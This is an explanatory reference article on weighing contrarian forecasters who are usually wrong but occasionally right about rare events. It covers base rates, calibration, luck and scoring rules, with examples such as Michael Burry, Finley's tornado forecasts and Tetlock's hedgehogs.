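# How to weigh contrarian forecasters who are usually wrong but sometimes right about rare, important events

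## What is a high-conviction contrarian, and which numbers describe one?

A high-conviction contrarian is a forecaster who gives a high probability to something that most other informed people think unlikely. Such forecasters predict stock-market crashes, wars, epidemics and technical breakthroughs, and most of their predictions fail. But a few of them have been right about a very large event when hardly anyone else was. Investors, governments and others who take advice about the future must therefore decide how much weight to give a new prediction from someone who has usually been wrong but was once right about something enormous.

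The American investor Michael Burry is a well-known example. He foresaw the collapse of the market in subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) that led to the 2008 financial crisis, and the book and film *The Big Short* made him famous. According to The Irish Times' *AI bubble?* (2025), he also bet against technology stocks when the dot-com boom ended. His later warnings have been less successful. In 2019 he predicted that passive investing would end in a crash, and in 2021 he described a speculative bubble in everything, larger than any before it. In 2022 he warned that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, could drop below 1,900 over the following years. It fell no lower than about 3,500 and stood near 7,000 by December 2025. His current warning is about AI. Rogelberg's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (2025) reports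 that he likens the chipmaker Nvidia to Cisco, whose shares soared and then collapsed around 2000. It is too early to count this warning as a miss, and Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry's Latest Portfolio* (2026) describes a sharp selloff in AI stocks that has drawn attention back to it.

Burry was right on the occasion that made him famous and has often been wrong since. An investor who holds AI stocks could fairly read this record either way, but neither reading gives a probability that AI stocks will crash.

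### Two meanings of "base rate"

Critics of a contrarian often say that the person has a "poor base rate". In statistics, however, a base rate belongs to events. It is how often events of a given kind happen, whoever forecasts them. If a certain kind of crash comes in two years out of a hundred, its base rate is 2% a year, and it would still be 2% if nobody had ever tried to forecast one. What the critics usually have in mind is the share of a forecaster's positive calls that come true. The name for that here is the hit rate. (Meteorologists use "hit rate" for something else, the share of events that the forecaster called in advance. In JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, the share of calls that come true is the "success ratio".)

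A hit rate is hard to interpret without the base rate. Being right 15% of the time would be dismal for someone forecasting rain in a wet country but remarkable for someone forecasting the exact day of earthquakes.

A record from 1884 shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Between March and May of that year, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts of the United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the counts. Finley called a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, so 72% of his calls were wrong. But tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases he forecast, a base rate of 1.8%. His hit rate was about fifteen times that, and he called more than half of the tornadoes. Someone making 100 calls at random would have got about two right, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*,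 a worked example from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre.

Finley preferred a different figure, the percentage of all his forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6%. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. The percentage correct is close to useless for rare events because it depends mostly on the many days when nothing happens.

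### Calls, probabilities and the consensus

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, from 0 to 100%. A contrarian is a forecaster whose number is far from the consensus. The consensus is the pooled or typical forecast of the other informed forecasters at the time. It may be a survey average, a betting market price, or the combined view of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, such as the one run by a US intelligence research agency that Brand (2015) describes in *Superforecasting*. Someone who says 2% when everyone else says 60% is a contrarian too, but the troublesome cases are mostly people far above the consensus.

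A call is a forecast that an unusual event has a probability above one half, and a false alarm is a call that does not come true. Counting either requires knowing which event the forecaster meant and by what date, but public warnings often leave this out. In February 2023 Burry posted the single word "Sell", without specifying an event. His figure of 1,900 for the S&P 500 gave a precise level but no firm date, and he said only that it "could" happen, which is not a probability. By a strict standard, some of his best-known misses are too vague to count as calls, so they could not count as successes either if the market did halve one day.

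Even a precise probability is hard to judge right or wrong by itself. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, since even a perfect forecaster's 60% predictions fail four times in ten. A set of forecasts is easier to judge, and it has two properties that should be assessed separately.

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Even trained experts can be very badly calibrated. The Irish Times (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 forecasts made by professional economic forecasters since 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident and were right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

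Discrimination is the degree to which a forecaster's predictions differ between events that happen and events that do not. A forecaster can have either property without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A neighbour who says "90%" before every wet day and "70%" before every dry one is terribly calibrated, but a listener who had worked out the pattern would always know whether it was going to rain.

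Conviction is a separate property. Meteorologists call the tendency to forecast extreme values "sharpness", and JWGFVR points out that a sharp forecast can still be wrong.

### A record of 100 forecasts

To illustrate these quantities, suppose there are 100 questions, each about whether some unusual event will happen by a fixed date, and five of the events happen. The consensus forecast is 5% on every question. A contrarian forecasts 60% on 20 of the questions and 2% on the other 80.

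| Questions | Number | Contrarian's probability | Consensus probability | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrarian's calls | 20 | 60% | 5% | 3 | 15% |
| All the others | 80 | 2% | 5% | 2 | 2.5% |
| Total | 100 | 13.6% on average | 5% | 5 | 5% |

The base rate is 5%. The contrarian's hit rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%, so 85% of the calls are false alarms. Calibration is very poor for the 60% forecasts: about 12 of the 20 events should have occurred, but only 3 did. It is quite good for the 2% forecasts, where 2 of the 80 events occurred, or 2.5%.

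However, the 20 questions the contrarian singled out included 3 of the 5 events. Events occurred at three times the base rate among those 20 questions and at half the base rate among the other 80. The contrarian's average probability was about 37% for the events that happened and about 12% for those that did not. This gap shows discrimination, which the consensus lacks. The consensus gave 5% on every question, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but does not indicate which events were more likely.

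The contrarian missed two of the five events. The contrarian gave those two a 2% chance, which was further from the truth than the consensus, and people tend to leave this out when they retell a famous success. If every call counts as a "yes" and everything else as a "no", the contrarian was right 81 times out of 100, while a person who never called anything would have been right 95 times. Gilbert made the same objection to Finley.

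Whether three large events are worth 17 false alarms depends on what the forecasts are for. JWGFVR give the example of fog at airports, where a missed event has such serious consequences that deliberate overforecasting may be justified. In *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), the economist Tyler Cowen asked the psychologist Philip Tetlock whether we want accuracy from forecasters or more awareness of extreme events. Tetlock replied that we want many things from them and that accuracy often does not come first. Comparing the contrarian with the consensus on accuracy requires a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe.

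### Three forecasters who look alike

Records of this shape are not peculiar to finance. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, describes a study of 284 experts who made 28,000 forecasts about international affairs. He calls "hedgehogs" those experts who apply one grand theory to many subjects with great confidence, and "foxes" those who distrust grand theories and adjust to events. The foxes were more accurate overall. But the hedgehogs occasionally got the most far-fetched predictions right, among them civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. They paid for these with a great many failures, including a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. (The Dow did pass 36,000 in 2021, many years too late for the people who had forecast it in the 1990s, which is one more reason to insist on dates.)

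These totals do not settle why the hits occurred. At least three quite different forecasters could produce them.

One is the constant alarmist, who always predicts disaster. The alarmist is sometimes right, because disasters do happen, but the prediction is the same before a crash as before a good year, so it carries no information. On the 100 questions above, someone who predicted every event would catch all five and have a hit rate of 5%, which is the base rate. The American author Harry Dent is at least close to this type. According to Kitco News' *'I'm selling my main house'* (2026), he made his name in 1993 by forecasting the boom of the 1990s and has spent decades warning about bubbles. In March 2026 he said he would reassess his forecast of a crash if none had begun by the end of the summer. None had, but in October he was keeping the forecast and selling his house. "Constant" is slightly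 unfair to him, since his 1993 forecast was of a boom. Housing may also yet fall, as contracts to buy existing homes had just dropped to their lowest level since records began in 2001, although prices were still up 1.3% on the year. But a fall would do little to show that his warnings had been informative, because he would have been giving them anyway.

A constant alarmist is easy to detect with the full table, but outsiders seldom have it. Newspapers print a pundit's warnings and have no reason to report when the pundit saw nothing to worry about. Someone who knows only that a forecaster made 20 calls and got 3 right has the first row of the table. That is enough to calculate the hit rate, but not to tell how many events the forecaster missed or how often such events happen overall.

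Another possibility is luck. A person who picked 20 of the 100 questions at random would catch one of the five events on average, and would catch three or more about 5% of the time. Many people make forecasts, though. Among a hundred such guessers, about five would do at least as well as the contrarian in the table, and those five are the ones the public would hear about. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, found something like this in forecasts of interest rates and inflation collected by the Wall Street Journal. The most accurate forecasters were those closest to conventional wisdom, but people most admired those who had made one or two spectacularly successful contrarian predictions, even though they were wrong more often than not. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, go further and argue that accurately predicting an extreme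 event can itself be a sign of poor judgment.

Some forecasters have real private information but give it too much weight. There is good evidence of this, though it comes from routine economic forecasting. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used a quarterly survey in which around 40 professionals forecast American growth, inflation, unemployment and similar quantities. Because the survey form shows every participant the latest official figures, the researchers could estimate how much of each forecast revision reflected public news or the forecaster's earlier beliefs. They attribute the rest to private information, and forecasters overreacted to it for the vast majority of variables. In the model fitted to the data, each forecaster receives a noisy private signal and underestimates the standard deviation of the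 noise by a factor of 2 to 5. Bayesian updating weights a signal by its precision, which is one over the square of that standard deviation, so these forecasters were treating their private information as 4 to 25 times as precise as it was.

The forecasters' private information was still useful. Adam and colleagues tested what would happen if each forecaster had relied on the group's average private signal, in which some of the individual noise cancels out, and the errors fell. The study shows that a professional can have real information and still be grossly overconfident. But these were mainstream economists forecasting a few quarters ahead, so the study doesn't show how many of the people who predict crashes and wars have any such information.

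If the contrarian in the table is a forecaster of this sort, the stated 60% is much too high, but the call is still informative. A listener could treat the 60% as 15%. Replacing a stated probability with how often events have followed such statements in the past is called recalibration. On those 20 questions, it would give a much better guide than the consensus forecast of 5%, provided the pattern lasts. How informative a call is depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the forecaster is to make the call when the event is going to happen than when it isn't. For a constant alarmist or a lucky guesser, the true ratio is 1, even if a short record suggests otherwise, and recalibration only leads back to the base rate. The rest of this reference covers how to tell the informed but overconfident forecaster from the other two, and how to use what that forecaster knows.

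## Do a famous correct call and strong conviction show skill?

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting what hardly anyone else expected is a sign of poor judgment, though people tend to take it as a sign of ability. They base this view on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and three years of forecasts by American economists.

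### Why poor forecasters make so many of the famous predictions

In the model, forecasters receive hints about the future that are partly noise. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a hint that points to one is probably exaggerated. A forecaster who accounts for this will discount the hint and seldom predict extremes, while one who trusts the hint will predict them often. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that people who don't understand this may give forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks".

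An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose inflation averages 3% and has a year-to-year standard deviation of one percentage point, so it exceeds 5% about one year in 44. Each forecaster receives a signal equal to the true figure plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of one point. The signal and the long-run average are equally reliable, so the best forecast is halfway between them. If the signal is 6%, a careful forecaster predicts 4.5% and an overreactor predicts 6%.

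The careful forecaster predicts inflation above 5% only after a signal above 7%, which comes about once in 430 forecasts. The overreactor needs only a signal above 5%, which comes about once in 13. Only 18% of the overreactor's predictions above 5% come true, against 61% of the careful forecaster's. But the overreactor makes so many more of them that it correctly predicts inflation above 5% about ten times as often. If there are equal numbers of both types, about ten out of every eleven people who correctly predicted inflation above 5% will be overreactors. Their typical error over all years is one percentage point, which is no better than forecasting 3% every time, while the careful forecasters' is 0.7 points.

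Both types in this example have equally good information. The famous hit mostly picks out people who misuse it.

The results of the laboratory experiments matched the model. Denrell says participants whose wild bets succeeded were remembered for them but were, on average, the worst predictors. He thinks personality explains some of this, because people who tolerate risk and don't mind standing apart make more unconventional predictions, and the same traits usually lead to wrong ones.

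The field data came from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists between July 2002 and July 2005. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average forecast. They then compared each economist's success at calling extreme outcomes with the economist's average error over all forecasts. The correlation was 0.53, so economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The analyst who called the most, six, had the worst overall record, missing the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

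Sung Won Sohn, an economist on the panel, came closest to the actual outcome in the last period of the data. He was one of the few who forecast high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He had visited a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand at $250 a pair, and he concluded that there must be plenty of money about. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

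Sohn's later record is better than this story suggests. The Korea Times (2010) reported that the Wall Street Journal had named him among its top five forecasters. According to CSU Channel Islands (2012), the university where he then taught, the Journal ranked him third of 52 for 2011. The Journal also listed him among the five economists whose forecasts for 2024 were closest. These rankings may reflect skill, but they are weaker evidence of it than they seem. With about 52 entrants, each has roughly a one-in-ten chance of placing in the top five in a given year by luck alone. Someone with no special ability who entered for 20 years would have over a one-in-four chance of placing there at least three times. Universities also don't issue press releases about the years in which their economists ranked poorly.

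The study covers only three years, and its most striking figure comes from a single analyst. It also counts fairly mild forecasts as extreme. If the average forecast for inflation is 3%, anything above 3.6% qualifies. Interest rates and inflation usually stay fairly close to what the panel expects, so someone who often strays far from the panel will almost inevitably have a large average error. An investor worried about a crash might gladly accept that in exchange for a warning.

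More importantly, the bold forecasters may still have had real information despite this result. In the inflation example they did, and a listener who scaled back their forecasts by the right amount would have done as well as one who followed the careful forecasters. Warwick Business School, where Denrell taught, concluded that investors and the media should follow little-known, conservative experts. That advice is sound for someone who has to take forecasts at face value, but less so for someone who can correct them.

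### How often luck produces such a record

The contrarian in the previous section got 3 of 20 calls right, when the base rate was 5%. Suppose a caller with no skill makes 20 calls about unrelated events, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of exactly k hits is C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of 20. The table compares this caller with one whose calls each have a 15% chance of coming true.

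| Hits in 20 calls | No skill (5% per call) | Real skill (15% per call) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 4% |
| One | 38% | 14% |
| Two | 19% | 23% |
| Three | 6% | 24% |
| Four or more | 1.6% | 35% |

The unskilled caller has about a 7.5% chance of getting three or more hits. (The previous section gave about 5% for a guesser because it fixed the number of events at five in 100, whereas here the number can vary.) If 30 unskilled people each make 20 calls, the chance that none of them gets three or more hits is 0.925 to the power 30, or about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them will have a record as good as the contrarian's.

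A single hit is even weaker evidence of skill, because an unskilled caller has a 64% chance of getting at least one hit in 20 tries. About 19 of 30 such callers would have one.

How much the record should change a listener's mind depends on how common skill is among people who make such calls. If 10 callers in 100 have the 15% hit rate and the other 90 have no skill, then on average 2.4 of the skilled callers and 5.4 of the unskilled ones will finish with exactly three hits. The contrarian would therefore have about a 31% chance of being skilled, up from 10%. Three hits in 20 are evidence of skill, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

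These sums hold only if the calls succeed or fail independently, and predictions of disaster often don't. Thirty people who had each predicted a crash every year from 2004 would all have been right in 2008. A forecaster who warned separately about house prices, banks and shares would have scored three hits from what was arguably one event. Forecasters also tend to get attention after a catastrophe, and if people examine forecasts only then, always predicting calamity "becomes a worthwhile strategy", as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) puts it.

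A better test of skill is whether good performance repeats. It did in the forecasting tournaments that produced the superforecasters. According to *Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex blog post on Tetlock's research, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy the next, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second.

The evidence for differences in skill is much weaker among professional economists. In *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010) tested whether everyone in the main American survey of professional forecasters could have the same ability, by comparing the real spread of results with a simulated spread produced by chance alone. They found little support for the idea that the best forecasters were innately better than the rest, though a small group seemed reliably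 bad. One likely reason is that tournament forecasters answer many separate questions that resolve quickly, while economists forecast a few quantities that are affected by the same shocks. People who call rare events have even fewer independent tests than economists.

### What hedgehogs get right

Philip Tetlock's study of hedgehogs and foxes, described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers a much wider range of subjects than Denrell and Fang's data. The hedgehogs were less accurate overall than the foxes but occasionally foresaw something as far-fetched as the civil war in Yugoslavia.

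The inflation example would lead us to expect this. A forecaster with a grand theory treats it like a strong signal and never discounts it, so they make many extreme predictions, and some come true.

Tetlock also found that about 15% of the events his experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of those they considered certain did not. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to build an elaborate case for whatever their theory implied. Experts whom the news media often consulted were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones.

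A hedgehog could answer that missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm, so it's unfair to count both errors equally. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores for this and several other defences, which narrowed the gap in scores but generally didn't close it. Researchers on superforecasting and Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare and extreme events, also disagree about how to weigh the two errors. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) describes the researchers as wanting many hits with few false alarms, while Taleb and his co-authors put warnings about systemic risk first and accept a high rate of false alarms. It's hard to see how Taleb's side can justify an extreme trade-off without tacitly judging how probable the disaster is, but it's also unclear how much superforecasting methods improve judgments about events this rare.

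*Have the Experts Been Weighed, Measured, and Found Wanting?* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan's review of Tetlock's book, argues that Tetlock understates how good experts are. Tetlock deliberately left out questions that specialists would have found too easy, so the study covers mostly matters on which experts disagree. Experts would presumably have done very well on the omitted questions, and ordinary people often would not. Caplan also pointed out that undergraduates did far worse than the experts when Tetlock gave them some of his questions.

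Tetlock's results are a poor defence of contrarians, though people often quote them as proof that experts know nothing. His study mostly compared experts with one another, and the hedgehogs, who most resembled an outsider with a bold theory, did worst. If Caplan's objection is right, a contrarian who disputes something that nearly all specialists agree on is in an even weaker position than the hedgehogs were, because Tetlock's questions mostly left such cases out.

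### What conviction is worth

A forecaster's confidence could still be useful if it rose and fell with accuracy. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, the Berkeley study that found economists 53% confident and 23% correct, offers some support for this. The economists were far too confident despite their experience and regular feedback, as The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) stresses. But when they claimed to be certain, they were right nearly three times as often as they were overall, so their confidence still helped identify their better forecasts.

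A listener can therefore learn something from a forecaster's confidence when it varies. A 70% forecast from someone who usually says 20% is worth noticing. The contrarian with 20 calls gave 60% every time, so that confidence doesn't help a listener tell which calls are more likely to be right.

Experience doesn't seem to cure overconfidence. In *Learning to be overprecise*, Merkle and Schreiber (2024) examined 20 years of a survey of financial professionals run by the German research institute ZEW. The participants gave more than 40,000 confidence intervals, ranges they expected to contain the outcome. The ranges were too narrow throughout the 20 years, and the group as a whole showed no sign of learning. Individuals widened their ranges after a miss and narrowed them after a hit, but they didn't widen them enough to become well calibrated. If contrarians react the same way, someone who has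 just had a famous success will be more confident about the next prediction even if the success was luck.

Professional forecasters judge their own reliability less well when they look further ahead. Economists at the New York Fed compared forecasters' estimates of their own uncertainty with their later errors. The two roughly matched on average for forecasts up to about a year ahead, but not for longer horizons. Many warnings of crashes and upheavals look more than a year ahead or give no date at all.

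### Why an honest forecaster might exaggerate

Exaggerated forecasts can come from a sensible response to rewards, not only from errors of judgment. Lichtendahl and Winkler, in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), analysed a forecaster who wants to beat a rival as well as be accurate. Such a forecaster should usually report a probability closer to 0 or 100% than the one they believe, and so will look overconfident even if their beliefs are perfectly calibrated.

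A contest that rewards only first place makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 forecasters enter a one-question contest, and all of them know that the event has a 5% chance of happening. The contest pays $1,000 to the forecaster whose probability is closest to the outcome (100% if the event happens, 0% if it doesn't), and ties split the prize. If everyone honestly says 5%, each can expect $10 on average. But a forecaster who says 4% instead will beat the other 99 whenever the event doesn't happen, and can expect $950. The others can work this out too, so their forecasts fall to 0%.

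At that point, a lone forecaster who says 100% will win the whole $1,000 prize if the event happens. A 5% chance of that is worth $50, about five times what each person in the crowd can expect. Others will follow until five people are saying 100% and 95 are saying 0%. Everyone then expects $10 again, and nobody can gain by switching. The 100 answers still average 5%, but nobody reports 5%, although everyone believes it. One time in twenty, the event will happen, and five people with no special knowledge will have given it a 100% chance.

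*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a contest to forecast a quantity such as growth, in which each contestant has some private information. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the private signal and what everyone already believes. If the signal has precision t and the shared belief has precision v, the honest weight on the signal is t/(t + v). When very many contestants compete for one prize, the weight is always higher, at (√(t² + 4tv) − t)/2v. If the signal and the shared belief are equally precise, the weight rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. In the earlier inflation example, the careful forecaster with a signal of 6% would forecast about 4.9% in such a contest instead of 4.5%.

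Contestants exaggerate because a winner has to be right when few others are. The honest forecast is the one most likely to be exactly right, so moving slightly away from it barely lowers the chance of being right. But most competitors are clustered around the shared belief, so moving away from them immediately reduces the number of people who would share the prize. In the extreme case where nobody has private information, contestants spread out over the whole range of possible outcomes in proportion to how likely each one is. Someone will then have predicted almost any extreme result, purely because the contest rewards being different.

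Concern for reputation can instead move forecasts towards the shared belief. Ottaviani and Sørensen also studied forecasters whose clients judge them on both the forecast and the outcome. If the clients assume that forecasts are honest, forecasters can look better informed by moving towards the shared belief, since well-informed people are usually close to it. Theory alone therefore can't predict which way a given forecaster will lean. The studies of company earnings forecasts that they review suggest that forecasters exaggerate their differences from the shared belief.

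These incentives also weaken one part of Denrell and Fang's case. Denrell says he and Fang chose the Wall Street Journal's survey because its forecasters had no incentive to slant their predictions. But the Journal usually rewarded the most accurate forecaster with a write-up, and Ottaviani and Sørensen use this survey as an example of a contest. Mitchell and Pearce studied the same panel's forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates, and their results are consistent with independent economists making more radical predictions than economists at financial institutions. An independent consultant presumably has more to gain from publicity. Some of the bold economists in Denrell and Fang's data may therefore have had good judgment and made bold forecasts to get noticed. Either way, a reader who took their forecasts literally would have been misled.

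The economist Owen Lamont, who had spent two years at a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that what forecasters "get paid for is their reputation". His *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) analysed two decades of year-end forecasts in Business Week and found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. However, the economist Stark had already tested an earlier version of this work on a different survey, and *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts Lamont's results. That survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast, so its participants have less to gain from standing out, which might explain the difference. The link between seniority and boldness is the least secure finding in this group.

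LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* repeats Lichtendahl and Winkler's advice to correct for exaggeration by shifting an expert's stated probabilities towards 50%. This is poor advice for rare events. It would lower the contrarian's 60% forecasts only to perhaps 55%, although such calls have come true 15% of the time, and it would raise the 2% forecasts, which were about right. The correction needs to move a high probability towards the base rate, and listeners can judge how far only from the forecaster's record.

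*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new design for forecasting competitions because standard ones often let weaker entrants win by chance and encourage entrants to misreport what they believe. Public commentary resembles a standard competition, except that hardly anyone keeps the full scores.

### When a hit does show skill

A hit can still be good evidence of skill if it meets three conditions. The forecaster must have specified the event and a date in advance, so that nobody can stretch the prediction afterwards to fit what happened. A record from the time, such as a survey or a market price, should show that other informed people thought the event improbable, because many things look surprising only in the retelling. The hit must also come from a complete list of the forecaster's calls. Sohn's inflation forecast meets all three conditions, and the 43rd and 49th places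 are known only because the Journal kept the complete list.

People skip the list more often than any other condition, and knowing that their examples are biased doesn't protect them. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people examples of successful companies whose founders were either all college dropouts or all graduates, then asked them to bet on a new company. The participants recognised that the examples were biased, but the examples still swayed their bets.

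Suppose a forecaster correctly called two unrelated events, and everyone else had given each a 5% chance. If the forecaster made only those two calls, the chance of getting both right by luck was 1 in 400. Over 40 such calls, a forecaster with no skill would get at least two right about 60% of the time. Even when a forecaster is right two times out of two, it also matters how many other people were making such calls. If 400 people with no skill each made two, on average one of them would get both right.

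## How should a record of many misses and a few large hits be scored?

To score a contrarian's complete list of forecasts, statisticians give each one a penalty that depends on both the stated probability and the outcome, then average the penalties over all the questions. This is better than counting hits and misses, which leaves out the probabilities and so treats a wrong forecast made at 99% the same as one made at 55%.

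### Scores that reward honesty

The penalty must not give forecasters a reason to say something they don't believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a website that collects and scores forecasts, gives an example of a score that does, in which forecasters receive the probability they gave to what happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average. A forecast of 5% averages 0.80, so forecasters score better by understating the probability.

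Under a proper scoring rule, honesty always gives the best expected score. The two most common are the Brier score and the log score, and for both of them lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected scores are:

- Brier: p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p.
- Log: −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), whose slope is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), so it falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards.

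The Brier formula has two parts. The first, p(1 − p), applies even to a perfect forecaster because the event itself is uncertain. The second, (q − p)², is the penalty for getting the probability wrong.

### Brier and log scores on rare events

The Brier penalty on a single question can't exceed 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. If the forecaster gave it one chance in a million, the Brier penalty is only 1.00, but the log penalty is 13.8. The Brier score therefore penalizes someone who thought a disaster unlikely almost as much as someone who thought it practically impossible. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

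The scores also penalize small errors differently. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how quickly the expected penalty grows as a forecast moves away from the true probability. This rate is the same at every probability for the Brier score, but proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score, so an error of one percentage point increases the expected log penalty about five times as much near 5% as near 50%.

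Forecasts of rare events can have little effect on an average Brier score that also covers ordinary questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half are about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the coin flips gets a better score, about 0.10. Risk managers have often worried about this problem, according to *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025). A contrarian's forecasts of rare events should therefore be averaged separately.

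A single wrongly recorded outcome can also ruin a good forecaster's average log score, and Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when an AI search system decided how questions had turned out. Metaculus limits the damage by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Capping the penalty instead would make the score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, considers such a cap, which treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% if the event happens. Someone who believes the chance is one in two thousand can then expect a better score by claiming 0%, since the penalty is the same if the event happens and smaller if it doesn't.

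### The 100 forecasts scored

In the invented record, the contrarian gave a probability of 60% on 20 questions and 2% on the other 80, while the consensus gave 5% on all 100. The table shows the penalty per question for each kind of outcome.

| Outcome | Questions | Brier, consensus | Brier, contrarian | Log, consensus | Log, contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call came true | 3 | 0.9025 | 0.1600 | 3.00 | 0.51 |
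| False alarm | 17 | 0.0025 | 0.3600 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Event without a call | 2 | 0.9025 | 0.9604 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| No event, no call | 78 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average | 100 | 0.0475 | 0.0855 | 0.199 | 0.265 |

The consensus does better than the contrarian on both the Brier and log scores. Under the Brier score, the contrarian gains 0.74 points on the consensus with each hit and loses 0.36 with each false alarm, so one hit offsets about two false alarms. Under the log score, one hit offsets nearly three, but the contrarian has almost six false alarms for every hit.

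If six of the 20 calls had been hits, the contrarian would have won on the log score, by 0.253 to 0.287, but the consensus would still have won on the Brier score, by 0.0745 to 0.0795. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that every proper score favours the true probabilities, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration. When the two scores rank a contrarian differently, whether the contrarian did better depends on how much one minds extreme errors.

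MacKay also describes a standard way of splitting an average Brier score, which shows where the contrarian went wrong. Forecasting the base rate every time would score 0.0475. The contrarian's discrimination improves on this by 0.0025, but poor calibration adds 0.0405, for a total of 0.0855. The contrarian did know something, but overconfidence worsened the score 16 times as much as that knowledge improved it. Recalibration is an attempt to remove the error that overconfidence added.

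But judging forecasters on calibration alone can favour the one who knows less. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. They look badly calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten. The better-informed forecaster still gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

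### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose nobody looks at the record until a disaster happens. On the five events that occurred, the contrarian's average Brier score is 0.48 and the consensus's is 0.90, which reverses the ranking. An alarmist who said 100% every time would do better still, with a perfect 0 on those five questions, despite an average of 0.95 over all 100.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir, Ravazzolo and Gneiting call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* includes the example of the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. After a trial over the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, though the scientists later won their appeal. Even good earthquake forecasts usually give low probabilities, so a forecaster can forecast well and still appear to have dismissed the danger.

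They used a simulation to show how strong the effect can be. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of one-third, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of two-thirds. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run average and always forecast zero. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5. They drew 10,000 outcomes and measured how far off each forecaster was on average.

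| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

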